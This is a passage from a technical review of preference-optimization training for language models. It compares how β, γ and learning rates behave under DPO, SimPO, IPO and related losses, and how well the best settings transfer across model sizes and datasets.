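Plain DPO multiplies β by a sum over tokens, while length-normalized DPO and SimPO multiply it by an average, so dividing a length-normalized DPO or SimPO β by the number of tokens gives the equivalent β for plain DPO. For a 500-token response, a length-normalized β of 5 weights each token like a DPO β of 0.01, and SimPO's 2.5 weights it like 0.005.

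The figure for SimPO is only a rough guide, because γ raises the starting weight. When L⁺ and L⁻ are equal and γ = 1.4, the logistic factor starts at σ(1.4) = 0.80 instead of 0.5. A β of 2.5 then scales each token's starting gradient about as much as a DPO β of 0.008 does.

IPO's τ applies to a sum, as DPO's β does, but the two losses behave differently when τ and β are equal. With both set to 0.1, IPO's gradient is zero at a margin of 5 nats, while DPO's gradient weight has only fallen from 0.050 to 0.038. The IPO gradient also starts out 200 times as large. AdamW cancels that factor, but a clipping limit chosen for DPO would shrink nearly every IPO gradient. The IPO formula also varies between papers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* writes the loss as (βΔ − 1)², which doubles the target margin to 1/β.

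Dividing the length-normalized β by response length doesn't give an equivalent DPO β when the two responses differ in length. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 500, and the length-normalized β is 5. Each chosen token gets the weight it would have under plain DPO with β = 0.05, and each rejected token the weight it would have with β = 0.01. No single DPO β can reproduce both weights, since plain DPO weights every token in the pair equally. Averaging over tokens therefore changes the direction of the step as well as its size, and Adam doesn't cancel a change of direction.

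In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much unequal lengths matter. They used plain DPO to train the 13B Tülu 2 SFT model separately on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. The SFT model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks. Training on longer chosen responses raised this average to 51.0, but training on shorter ones cut it to 40.6 and lowered the IFEval score from 37.2 to 6.0.

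Lu and colleagues then randomly sampled the same number of tokens from both responses and computed the margin from only those tokens. When the chosen responses were shorter, the average recovered to 49.7, the same as before training. They attribute the earlier drop to DPO underestimating the reward of short chosen responses. Another possible explanation, based on the entanglement formulas, is that a long rejected response tends to have the larger gradient and can therefore lower both responses' probabilities. Under either explanation, averaging over tokens should help most when the chosen response is shorter than the rejected one.

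Averaging doesn't have to change the scale of β. Lu and colleagues also tried multiplying the averaged margin by the mean length of the two responses, which is the same as standard DPO when the lengths are equal. This let them keep β = 0.1, and the model scored 52.4, compared with 52.8 for standard DPO.

### How scores spread over a grid

Ahrabian and colleagues measured sensitivity instead of comparing only the best runs. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preference data about safety and helpfulness, using learning rates from 1e-6 to 2e-5, one or three epochs, and a batch size of 256. The grid took roughly 86,000 GPU hours. A separate reward model scored the trained models' responses to prompts from another dataset.

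| | DPO | Length-normalized DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β values | 0.01 to 0.5 | 1.0 to 3.5 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| γ values | – | – | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| Combinations of β and γ | 5 | 6 | 24 |
| Best score relative to DPO's | – | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| KL divergence of the best run relative to DPO's | – | −26.0% | −20.7% |

The best runs of DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO scored nearly the same. Across the whole grid, length-normalized DPO and SimPO had higher average scores than DPO, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. DPO scored highest at low β, but its results also varied most there. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend a β of 0.05 as a compromise.

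The paper says DPO's performance drops sharply away from its best setting. The best DPO model won 47.5% of the time against the best SimPO model. When the runs at the 75th percentile of each method were compared, DPO won 44.3%. That is a real but modest disadvantage for someone who can do only a few runs.

The choice of β values probably explains some of the difference in sensitivity. The β values tested span a factor of 50 for DPO but only 3.5 for length-normalized DPO. The models' responses averaged about 120 tokens or fewer. If the training responses were about as long, the length-normalized values of 1.0 to 3.5 correspond to only 0.008 to 0.03 in plain DPO. They would then cover just the low end of the DPO grid, where DPO did best, and leave out the equivalents of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A fairer test would convert the values to the same scale and give each loss the same range.

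Still, DPO's large variation at low β suggests that averaging has some benefit of its own. Perhaps this is because averaging adjusts for length when a dataset mixes short answers and long essays, which may be one reason Tülu 3 did better with the averaged loss than with plain DPO.

### What restrains SimPO

SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss measures how far the model has moved. Meng and colleagues nevertheless found a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, which they credit to a small learning rate, varied preference data, and the general robustness of language models to forgetting. The small learning rate therefore helps keep the model close to its starting point, as a reference model would. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) goes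 further and argues that with SimPO "training until convergence is never feasible".

Reusing a β from DPO makes matters worse. Lu and colleagues wanted to train with all their losses at β = 0.1 for three epochs, but SimPO collapsed with those settings, so they went back to its published β of 2.5 and a single epoch. The collapse probably has to do with the ratio γ/β, which is the lead per token that the loss treats as a tie. Their γ was 0.3 for two of their three models and 1.4 for Llama 3 8B. If they had used the same values with β = 0.1, the ratio would have been 3 or 14 nats. At a lead of 3 nats, chosen tokens are typically 20 times as likely as rejected ones. If chosen tokens have a probability of 0.6, rejected ones would have to fall to 0.03, which would do great damage to ordinary text that the two responses share. The gradient also hardly weakens as the lead grows. With γ = 0.3, the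 logistic factor falls only from 0.57 to 0.55 as the lead goes from 0 to 1 nat.

SimPO can also fail at its usual β. In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues trained each model at the same learning rate for every loss. At 4e-7, SimPO beat DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaging 64.1 across benchmarks against DPO's 62.8. At 1e-6, SimPO cut the 13B Tülu 2 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.6 to 29.6, while DPO raised it to 43.4. The models and γ values also differed, so the learning rate isn't the only possible cause. SimPO also collapsed in the mathematics runs by Xu and colleagues.

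A published learning rate can also be too low. *GAW-PO* (2026) compares a new loss with older ones, using the Olmo 3 Instruct recipe as a starting point. With β = 10, SimPO didn't learn at its published learning rate of 1e-6, so the comparison used 2e-6. In the same setup, KTO had to stay at 1e-6 because higher rates degrade its training at β = 0.1.

IPO's fixed goal hasn't reliably protected models either. Meng and colleagues tuned IPO over goals from 0.5 to 50 nats, choosing among settings as they did for the other losses. Training still lowered the scores on GSM8K:

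| Model | SFT | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, trained from the base model | 46.3 | 38.7 | 22.7 | 39.0 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 50.7 |

Mathematics scores fell the most with IPO on one model and the least with IPO on the other. The methods were tuned for chat, so these scores don't show the best each loss could do on mathematics. They do show that settings found by a careful search can look good on one kind of test and still leave the model worse than before on another.

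### The best learning rates in *Normalized Rewards*

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, tuned four losses on three models. Besides DPO and SimPO, they tested N-DPO and N-SimPO, which average over tokens and add a penalty:

λ · [log((exp L⁺ + exp L⁻) / (exp L₀⁺ + exp L₀⁻))]²

The penalty is zero when the two average token probabilities, exp L⁺ and exp L⁻, add up to the same total as under the reference model. It therefore discourages both probabilities from falling together, which the DPO loss does not penalize. The coefficient λ must also be tuned.

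Each model trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. Im and colleagues chose the settings by win rate on AlpacaEval 1, an older version of the chat benchmark, and these were the best learning rates:

| Model | Rates tried | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3e-8, 1e-7, 3e-7 | 1e-7 | 3e-7 | 1e-7 | 1e-7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1e-7, 3e-7, 1e-6 | 3e-7 | 1e-6 | 3e-7 | 1e-6 |
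| OLMo 7B SFT | 1e-7, 3e-7, 1e-6 | 3e-7 | 1e-6 | 1e-7 | 3e-7 |

The best learning rate for every loss was between 1e-7 and 1e-6, so none of these losses did best at the low end of SFT rates. But the grids never went above 1e-6, and N-DPO did best at the highest rate tested on all three models, so its true optimum may be higher. DPO's best rate is more trustworthy because it was always in the middle of the grid, although its best β was always the lowest tested (0.01 or 0.03).

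N-DPO's best learning rate was about three times DPO's on every model. The penalty may permit larger steps, but N-DPO also averages over tokens and uses β values on a different scale, so we can't tell from the table which of these explains the difference. With the penalty, N-DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points higher than without it. The N-DPO scores in that comparison differ from the main results by 2 to 4 points, so the gain from the penalty is uncertain.

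SimPO had the most uneven results. It beat DPO by 3 to 5 points on Mistral and Llama, but on OLMo it reached only 5.2%, compared with 9.0% for DPO and 4.5% before training. The lowest β, γ and learning rate in the grid worked best on OLMo, which suggests that even smaller updates might have been better. SimPO's γ is also hard to copy from one paper to another. Im and colleagues multiply it by β inside the loss, so their γ of 1.6 with β = 3 would be 4.8 in the original formula.

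### Comparisons with equal tuning

Meng and colleagues tuned more carefully than researchers had in many earlier comparisons. They found that the best learning rate varies between methods and "greatly influences the benchmark performance", so they searched four rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6 for each loss. SimPO's best rate was different in each of their four setups, and the four rates spanned that entire range. But they searched three values of β for DPO, and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. If they tried every combination, they tested 48 settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO, which gave SimPO more chances of a good score.

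Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave eight losses a more equal search, with at least six values of β and four learning rates each. Both teams trained an 8B Llama base model first on the dialogues in UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback, though from slightly different versions of Llama. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard:

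| | DPO | IPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 | 15.9 | 17.8 | 23.4 | 7.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 21.5 | 2.5 |

SimPO's lead shrank by two thirds, and the 95% confidence intervals, each about ±2 points, now overlap. On a summarization task with a 3B model, seven of the eight losses produced win rates between 90% and 93%.

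One difference did survive, between losses that depend only on how the chosen response compares with the rejected one and losses that treat each response separately. On the 8B model, the first group (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which like SimPO has no reference model) scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard. The four losses in the second group, including APO-zero, scored between 13.5 and 17.3. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, so a perfect separation would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. The difference also appeared on Mistral 7B, but not clearly on the 3B model. APO-zero can still be a good choice in other settings, since it was the best of the losses that Hugging Face tried for SmolLM3.

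A loss that performs poorly at first can do better after a wider hyperparameter search. In the early Tülu 3 experiments, both SimPO runs ended below the SFT checkpoint. Geng and colleagues tuned SimPO on the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, trying learning rates from 5e-8 to 3e-7 and four pairs of β and γ. It gained 5.2 points over SFT, only one point less than length-normalized DPO. The early experiments used different data and an earlier SFT checkpoint, so the lower learning rates may not account for all of the improvement.

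*Pre-DPO* (2025) used a smaller search. It fixed the learning rate at 6e-7, tried seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then tested four learning rates on the two best settings for each loss. That made 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, a much smaller imbalance than 12 to 48. But this search can miss a β that does poorly at 6e-7 and would have won at another learning rate.

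Using the same hyperparameter values for every loss is not a fair alternative. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5B Qwen model and found that none was significantly better at GSM8K, while SimPO was clearly worse. With three properly randomized runs each, SimPO scored 38.7% and DPO 49.1%. But Li trained SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which sets a target lead of 5 nats per token, although Li says each variant used its published defaults. The same settings gave the best score on a 7B model with LoRA, so they don't always fail, but the 1.5B result isn't evidence against a properly tuned SimPO.

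Li's test was also too weak to show that the other variants are equivalent to DPO. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO over five runs, but the difference still missed the strict threshold Li set to correct for 19 comparisons. Li nevertheless concludes that the choice of loss function changes scores by only about one point. The retuned comparisons support the weaker claim that most published gaps between DPO, IPO and SimPO are small enough to close with a better learning rate or β.

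## Do the best settings transfer between models and datasets?

The best settings often don't transfer. In one comparison, the best learning rate and β for a 1.7B model were nearly the worst for a 4B model of the same family. At 8B and 14B, the best setting on one preference dataset was the worst on another. Other studies found that the two hyperparameters hardly mattered, but most of them used tasks or measures that were unlikely to reveal the harm from poor settings.

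### Eight models on one grid

Mahadik and colleagues ran the large comparison, published in October 2026, on five sizes of Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B) and three Llama models (1B, 3B and 8B). They first trained every model with SFT on the Olmo 3 Instruct data at a learning rate of 3e-5, then ran one epoch of plain DPO on Dolci, the Olmo 3 Instruct preference data. The DPO epoch took about 2,031 steps with a batch size of 128.

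All eight models shared a grid of nine settings, combining learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The Qwen3 grids were extended where the results looked promising, to a total of 18 settings for the 4B model and to learning rates as low as 8e-8 for the 14B model. The largest β in any grid was 0.08, below the common value of 0.1.

Mahadik and colleagues tested each trained model on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, for which two different judge models rated every written answer. The other seven, which the paper calls static, have fixed scoring rules and cover science questions, school mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following exact instructions. To combine benchmarks with different scales, the researchers expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the benchmark's mean and averaged the results. Each setting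 had only one training run, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings are probably due to chance.

The gaps at 4B are too large to dismiss that way. Across 16 settings, with learning rates from 1e-6 to 8e-6 and β from 0.01 to 0.08, the best and worst models were 295 Elo points apart, which means the best model would win about 84% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points. If both figures refer to the same best model, the worst model was about 119 points below the checkpoint and would lose to it about two times out of three.

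### How the best learning rate changes with size

The table gives the best learning rate and β for each Qwen3 model. An asterisk marks a learning rate at the edge of the range tested for that model, so the true optimum may lie outside that range.

| Model | Best for chat | Best for static benchmarks | Best overall | SFT rate ÷ best chat rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 8e-6\*, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4 |
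| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6\*, 0.01 | 8e-6\*, 0.01 | 7.5 |
| 4B | 4e-7\*, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 | 75 |
| 8B | 4e-7\*, 0.01 | 4e-6\*, 0.01 | 1e-6, 0.01 | 75 |
| 14B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6\*, 0.02 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 75 |

The SFT learning rate was the same for every model, but the DPO rate that gave the best chat quality was 4 to 75 times smaller, depending on the model. The ten-times rule would have given a DPO rate of 3e-6, which is reasonable for the two small models but far too high for chat quality in the others. The 5e-7 used in the 2023 recipes would have been a much better guess for those. The exact ratios mean little, because a sweep of SFT rates found no single best value among the moderate ones. For example, an SFT rate of 1e-5 would have reduced the ratio of 75 to 25 with the same DPO rate.

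Mahadik and colleagues also fitted a smooth surface to the chat scores at each model size. The learning rate at its peak rises from 0.6B to 1.7B, then falls as size increases to 14B. The initial rise is doubtful because it appears in the best overall settings but not in the best chat settings, and at 0.6B the two judges ranked the nine shared settings in somewhat opposite orders.

The later decline is better supported, because the best learning rates for chat also fell with size in the Llama models, from 4e-6 at 1B to 2e-6 at 3B and 1e-6 at 8B, although the 8B model comes from a different release. The best learning rates for static benchmarks show no trend with size.

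### Rankings that reverse

To see whether a small model could stand in for a large one, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine shared settings by chat score at each model size and compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.70 between the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and 0.48 to 0.82 among the three larger models. Every correlation between one of the two smaller models and one of the three larger ones was negative, ranging from −0.72 to −0.13. With only nine settings, correlations between about −0.7 and 0.7 can easily arise by chance, so the consistent pattern is more convincing than most of the individual values.

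Their measure of what a bad transfer costs is normalized regret:

regret = (best score − score of the chosen setting) / (best score − worst score)

Regret is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. Within the shared grid, a learning rate of 4e-6 with β = 0.01 gave the best overall score at both 0.6B and 1.7B. The same setting had a regret of 0.997 at 4B but only 0.287 at 8B, so regret doesn't simply grow with the difference in model size.

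The two groups were also trained with different software. The 0.6B and 1.7B models used ordinary data parallelism, which puts a full copy of the model on each GPU. The larger ones used DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which splits the model across GPUs and normally keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Mahadik and colleagues list the precision of all runs only as bfloat16. If the small models had only 16-bit weights, rounding would have erased many small updates and made high learning rates look better than they are. This can't explain every reversal, because Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both used ZeRO-3 and their rankings still had a correlation of −0.40.

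### Moving to another preference dataset

Mahadik and colleagues then repeated the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The last two columns give the regret from taking the best setting on one dataset and using it on the other:

| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Dolci setting used on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback setting used on Dolci |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
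| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best and worst settings swapped places. But a regret of 1 only means that no other setting in the grid did worse. It doesn't measure how much quality differs between settings, because one of the nine models would have had a regret of 1 even if all of them had been almost equally good.

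Run length changed along with the dataset. UltraFeedback is smaller, so one epoch took about 469 steps, compared with 2,031 for Dolci. The peak learning rate times the number of steps, a rough measure of how far AdamW can move a parameter, is 0.0019 for the best UltraFeedback setting and 0.0020 for the best Dolci setting at 8B and 14B. This similarity suggests that much of the apparent difference between datasets is a difference in run length. It may be a coincidence, since the best UltraFeedback setting used the highest learning rate in the grid, 4e-6, and a higher one might have done better. Training on 60,000 of the Dolci pairs would test this.

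Run length doesn't explain the change in the best β. The shorter UltraFeedback runs should have needed less restraint, but their best β was higher. On Dolci, at 8B with a learning rate of 4e-6, β = 0.01 had a regret of 0.287, while β = 0.04 was the worst setting in the grid. This is also unexpected, because under AdamW a higher β should have kept the model closer to the reference and limited the harm from a high learning rate. With one run per setting, it's hard to know how much weight to give this result.

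### Why the validation loss picks badly

Choosing the setting with the lowest DPO loss on held-out pairs would take the least compute. Mahadik and colleagues tried this with 1,300 pairs, and the chosen settings had an average regret of 0.62 for chat and 0.50 for static benchmarks. A random pick would average 0.5 if the scores in a grid were evenly spread. At 0.6B, the model with the lowest loss was the worst at chat.

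Loss values aren't comparable across β, and they are an inconsistent guide to performance even at a fixed β. When Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates separately within each β, the correlation between a low loss and a high overall score ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B.

In an earlier set of runs, choosing settings by held-out loss produced models that ranked near the bottom for chat. An automatic search tried 20 settings at each model size, starting from SFT checkpoints trained slightly differently from those in the main experiments. At 1.7B, the selected learning rate was 4.7e-5, above the SFT rate in the main experiments, and the model ranked 16th of 18 for chat. At 4B, the selected rate was 2.6e-5, 65 times the best chat rate in the later grid. That model ranked 16th of 19 for chat but first on the static benchmarks.

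A model can therefore keep its knowledge while its written answers get worse. Five of the seven static benchmarks don't test the model's writing, because they only compare the probabilities of given answer options. The validation loss doesn't test it either, because it compares the probabilities of two existing responses.

### Chat scores or static scores

Settings that scored well on one chat benchmark mostly scored well on the others. The average correlation between pairs of chat benchmarks was 0.47 at 0.6B and between 0.57 and 0.84 at the other sizes. For static benchmarks it was between −0.10 and 0.27, and for some pairs the rankings of settings were nearly opposite. A team that tunes on one static benchmark may be choosing a setting that suits only the skill it tests. This risk is smaller with a single chat benchmark, although part of the correlation between chat benchmarks may come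 from a shared judge and similar prompts.

Changing the judge made little difference for models of 1.7B and above. The rankings from the two judges, Qwen3-Next 80B and Gemma 4 31B, had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 when averaged over the four chat benchmarks. Rankings on individual benchmarks were less stable. At 14B, the two judges' rankings on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, had a correlation of only 0.45.

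On Llama 3.1 8B, the AlpacaEval 2 ranking correlated negatively with the rankings from all three other chat benchmarks, which closely matched one another. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the AlpacaEval judge may be more sensitive to details of the prompt because it outputs a single token without giving reasons. Many comparisons of preference losses and β values rely on AlpacaEval alone, so their best settings might not have scored highest on another chat benchmark.

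Which scores to use depends on what the model is for. Someone who wants a model that converses well should tune on several chat benchmarks and use static benchmarks to catch losses in particular skills. For Qwen3 4B, that would mean a learning rate of 4e-7 instead of the 2e-6 that gives the best static scores.

### Judging a run before it ends

Short runs on the target model are a better guide to its best settings than full runs on a smaller model. After 600 steps, about 30% of training, the overall ranking of the settings had a correlation with the final ranking of 0.85 at 0.6B and 4B, 0.90 at 1.7B, 0.76 at 8B and 0.63 at 14B. For the 4B model, choosing the best setting at that point gave zero regret, whereas copying the best setting from 1.7B gave almost the maximum regret.

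The learning-rate schedule makes this less surprising. The rate rose for the first 10% of the steps and then fell linearly to zero, so by 30% of the steps AdamW had used up about 46% of the total movement the schedule allowed. This only works if the partial run keeps the full run's schedule. A complete run 30% as long allows less total movement, so it would make high learning rates look safer than they are.

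Early rankings can also mislead. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, their correlation with the final chat ranking dropped to 0.08 after about 20% of training and recovered to 0.72 by 30%. On Llama, 20% of training was enough to identify the best setting at 3B and 8B but not at 1B. Using early scores to drop the weakest settings is safer than using them to pick the best one.

If a team tries nine settings, stops them all at 30% of training and finishes only the best two, training takes the equivalent of 9 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.1 full runs instead of nine. Evaluation takes additional compute. In the study, benchmark runs took 29% of the GPU time, although that included intermediate checkpoints and a second judge.

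### What adaptive search adds

Adaptive search methods use the results so far to decide which settings to try next. Mahadik and colleagues compared four of them with random search. TPE and CQR train every candidate to the end and use the finished runs to propose the next one. ASHA stops weak candidates early, and BOHB does the same but also uses earlier results to propose new ones. They simulated the searches by fitting four kinds of statistical model to the finished Qwen3 runs and having each method search the scores those models predicted. This took so little compute that they could repeat every search 25 times.

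Only CQR clearly beat random search under all four statistical models, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations in average chat score. The early-stopping methods did particularly well at 14B, where ASHA gained 0.29 and BOHB 0.24 under one of these statistical models. At 1.7B, no method had a clear advantage.

These gains took a lot of compute. Each search lasted eight times as long as a full run and trained two candidates at once, so it used the equivalent of 16 full runs, while the entire 8B grid contained only 15. With the equivalent of two full runs, no method beat random search, because the search usually ended before the method had enough results to learn from. For a team with enough compute for five or six runs, stopping bad runs early matters much more than the choice of search method.

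A sensible search on a new model would first fix the number of steps, since the best learning rate depends on it. It would then try three or four learning rates, each two or three times the previous one, with at least two values of β. If the best result lies at the edge of the grid, the search should extend the grid in that direction. For Qwen3 on Dolci, the best overall setting at every size used β = 0.01, the lowest value in the grids, so even 70 runs did not locate the optimum.

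### What to watch during a run

Training logs are more useful for spotting a failing run than for finding the best one. The average margin should rise, but a rising margin doesn't mean the model is improving. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B Base with DPO on long sums, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. When they picked the solutions at random, accuracy stopped improving halfway through training, but the margin kept growing until the end. When the model judged which solutions to pair, accuracy improved until three quarters of the way through.

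A margin that stays near zero can also be a sign that the preference labels are noisy. Hiss and colleagues saw this on GSM8K when the model had judged its own solutions. Its judgments bore little relation to a stronger model's judgments of quality, and training gained only 1.5 points. In such a case, a higher learning rate would only make the model fit the noise.

Most training software logs the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Mahadik and colleagues found that, within a fixed β, this share ranked learning rates almost perfectly for 0.6B and 1.7B models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but the correlations were negative for 4B and 8B models.

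Spikes in the gradient norm are worth investigating but don't always ruin a run. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, saw them at a learning rate of 5e-5, yet the finished model scored within two points of their best one. The most direct check is to save checkpoints and read their answers to a fixed set of prompts, looking for repetition, unusual length or compliance with requests the model used to refuse.

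### Studies with mild sensitivity

In some published sweeps, accuracy barely changes with the settings. In the paraphrase-detection sweeps of *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (March 2026), the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had an accuracy between 89.69% and 89.75% for β values from 0.1 to 0.5, and changing the learning rate made a difference of only about 0.1 points. Both differences are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.15 points for the development set of 40,430 examples, so the sweeps found no measurable effect of either setting.

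The settings could change almost nothing on this task, since the whole DPO stage added less than 0.2 points to the SFT result. The GPT-2 study gives a DPO formula without a reference model, and its model chooses between just two labels. The difference between the labels' log-probabilities is then the difference between their logits, so at β = 1 the formula is exactly the SFT loss. The two probabilities also sum to one, so they can't both fall. A task like this removes the main ways DPO goes wrong.

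Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral 8B with LoRA to prefer legal answers that the supplied documents support. They varied one hyperparameter at a time:

| β (learning rate 2e-5) | Accuracy | Learning rate (β = 0.1) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 70.1 | 5e-6 | 70.5 |
| 0.05 | 71.8 | 2e-5 | 73.7 |
| 0.1 | 73.7 | 5e-5 | 72.1 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 1e-4 | 69.4 |

Every trained model did far better than the untrained one, which scored 56.8. The differences among the trained models are hard to distinguish from noise because the test had only 373 pairs, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points.

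The measure is also easy to score well on. It counts how often the model gives the better of two existing responses a higher log-probability, which is very close to what DPO trains, so a model that had lost the ability to write a coherent answer could still score well. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the trained models write better answers, so their sweep provides little evidence about the risk of collapse in a chat model.

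### A smooth trade-off in molecule editing

A third study tested generated output and still found no collapse. In *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained models with LoRA to improve drug-like molecules, written as strings of characters, while keeping most of each molecule's structure. The table covers their hardest task, improving four properties at once. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average similarity to the original molecule on a scale from 0 to 1.

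| Learning rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1e-5 | 82.0%, 0.27 | 72.6%, 0.32 | 72.2%, 0.34 |
| 5e-6 | 74.4%, 0.35 | 66.4%, 0.39 | 64.6%, 0.39 |
| 1e-6 | 55.2%, 0.47 | 54.4%, 0.48 | 53.6%, 0.48 |
| 5e-7 | 53.2%, 0.49 | 52.6%, 0.49 | 51.2%, 0.49 |

The SFT model had a success rate of 51.8% and a similarity of 0.52. At the lowest learning rate, DPO barely changed the model, regardless of β. At 1e-5, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the success rate by almost ten points and preserved more of the original structure. This fits the explanation that, under AdamW, β has little effect until the margins have grown.

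Xiong and colleagues present the pattern as something users can adjust to suit their needs. That is fair within this range, but the best success rate was at the highest learning rate and lowest β they tried, so the sweep can't show where the pattern stops holding. A success also requires only one good molecule among several candidates, which hides many bad outputs. The settings still mattered a great deal, since a team that looked only at success would choose a learning rate of 1e-5, while one that needed to preserve the molecule's structure would choose a rate ten or twenty times lower.

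### A best beta of 5

Hiss and colleagues found the opposite of a flat landscape. In another experiment, they took easy sums that Qwen3 1.7B Base always solved and had the model judge which of its own correct solutions was better. They then trained it with LoRA for four epochs at a learning rate of 5e-6 and tested it on harder sums:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.6% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 14.6% |
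| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.1% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.8% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.8% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.6% |

The standard β of 0.1 halved the base model's accuracy. The best value, β = 5, still did worse than SFT. At β = 5, a pair loses half its initial gradient weight once its margin reaches 0.22 nats, compared with 11 nats at β = 0.1, so the higher value worked best because it limited how much the model learned from each pair.

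That makes sense if the labels were mostly noise, as Hiss and colleagues suspect. Both solutions in every pair were correct, and the model's rankings correlated only weakly with those of a much stronger judge (0.15 on average). Since 5e-6 was also the lowest learning rate in their search, a lower rate with an ordinary β might have protected the model just as well.

They also cite Tülu 3 and the work of Geng and colleagues as cases that needed a high β. Those projects used length-normalized DPO, where β = 5 equals about 0.025 in plain DPO for a 200-token response. On a common scale, their β was about 1/200 of the one that worked best here.

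### Why the results differ

Noise in the preference labels probably explains much of the variation in the best β. On GSM8K, Hiss and colleagues changed only how they ranked correct solutions, keeping the model and loss the same. DPO raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5% with a strong judge's rankings, to 69.3% with the model's own, and not at all with random ones. A high β or a low learning rate works better when labels carry little information, because moving away from the SFT checkpoint is then mostly a risk, but these settings give up real gains when labels are reliable.

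The task and the measure explain most of the results in which the settings made little difference. Two of the three studies that found small effects tested only whether a model could choose between given answers. Mahadik and colleagues found their 295-point gap in open-ended writing, where small changes in each token's probability can add up over a long answer.

LoRA is a weaker explanation. The legal and molecular studies used LoRA without any collapse, but Hiss and colleagues also used it, and DPO halved their model's accuracy. The GPT-2 study updated all the weights, and its results varied least across settings.

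The width of the grid explains even less. Franzone and colleagues varied both the learning rate and β by a factor of 20 and saw differences of about four points. The gap at Qwen3 4B was large enough to wipe out the whole benefit of DPO, yet that grid varied each setting by a factor of only eight.

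## Which changes to the loss or data allow larger steps?

The best-supported change is to give the chosen response slightly more weight than the rejected one. In the REDI runs on mathematics, the model collapsed at a learning rate of 1e-6 when both responses had equal weight, but not when the rejected response had a fifth less weight. Researchers have proposed many other remedies, but most experiments compare scores at one learning rate or report only the best score from a few. These comparisons can show that a remedy improves the model, but showing that it allows larger steps would require raising the learning rate, with and without the remedy, until each version fails. Most published scores also come from the people who proposed the remedy.

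### Making a joint fall costly

Write c for the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the reference model, and r for the same change in the rejected response. The margin is c − r, so the DPO loss stays the same if both log-probabilities fall by k nats. Three remedies make such a fall costly:

| Loss | Formula | Effect when both fall by k nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −log σ(β(c − r)) | None |
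| DPO-Positive | −log σ(β(c − r − λ · max(0, −c))) | Same as losing λk nats of margin |
| DPO-Shift | −log σ(β(c − f · r)) | Same as losing (1 − f)k nats of margin |
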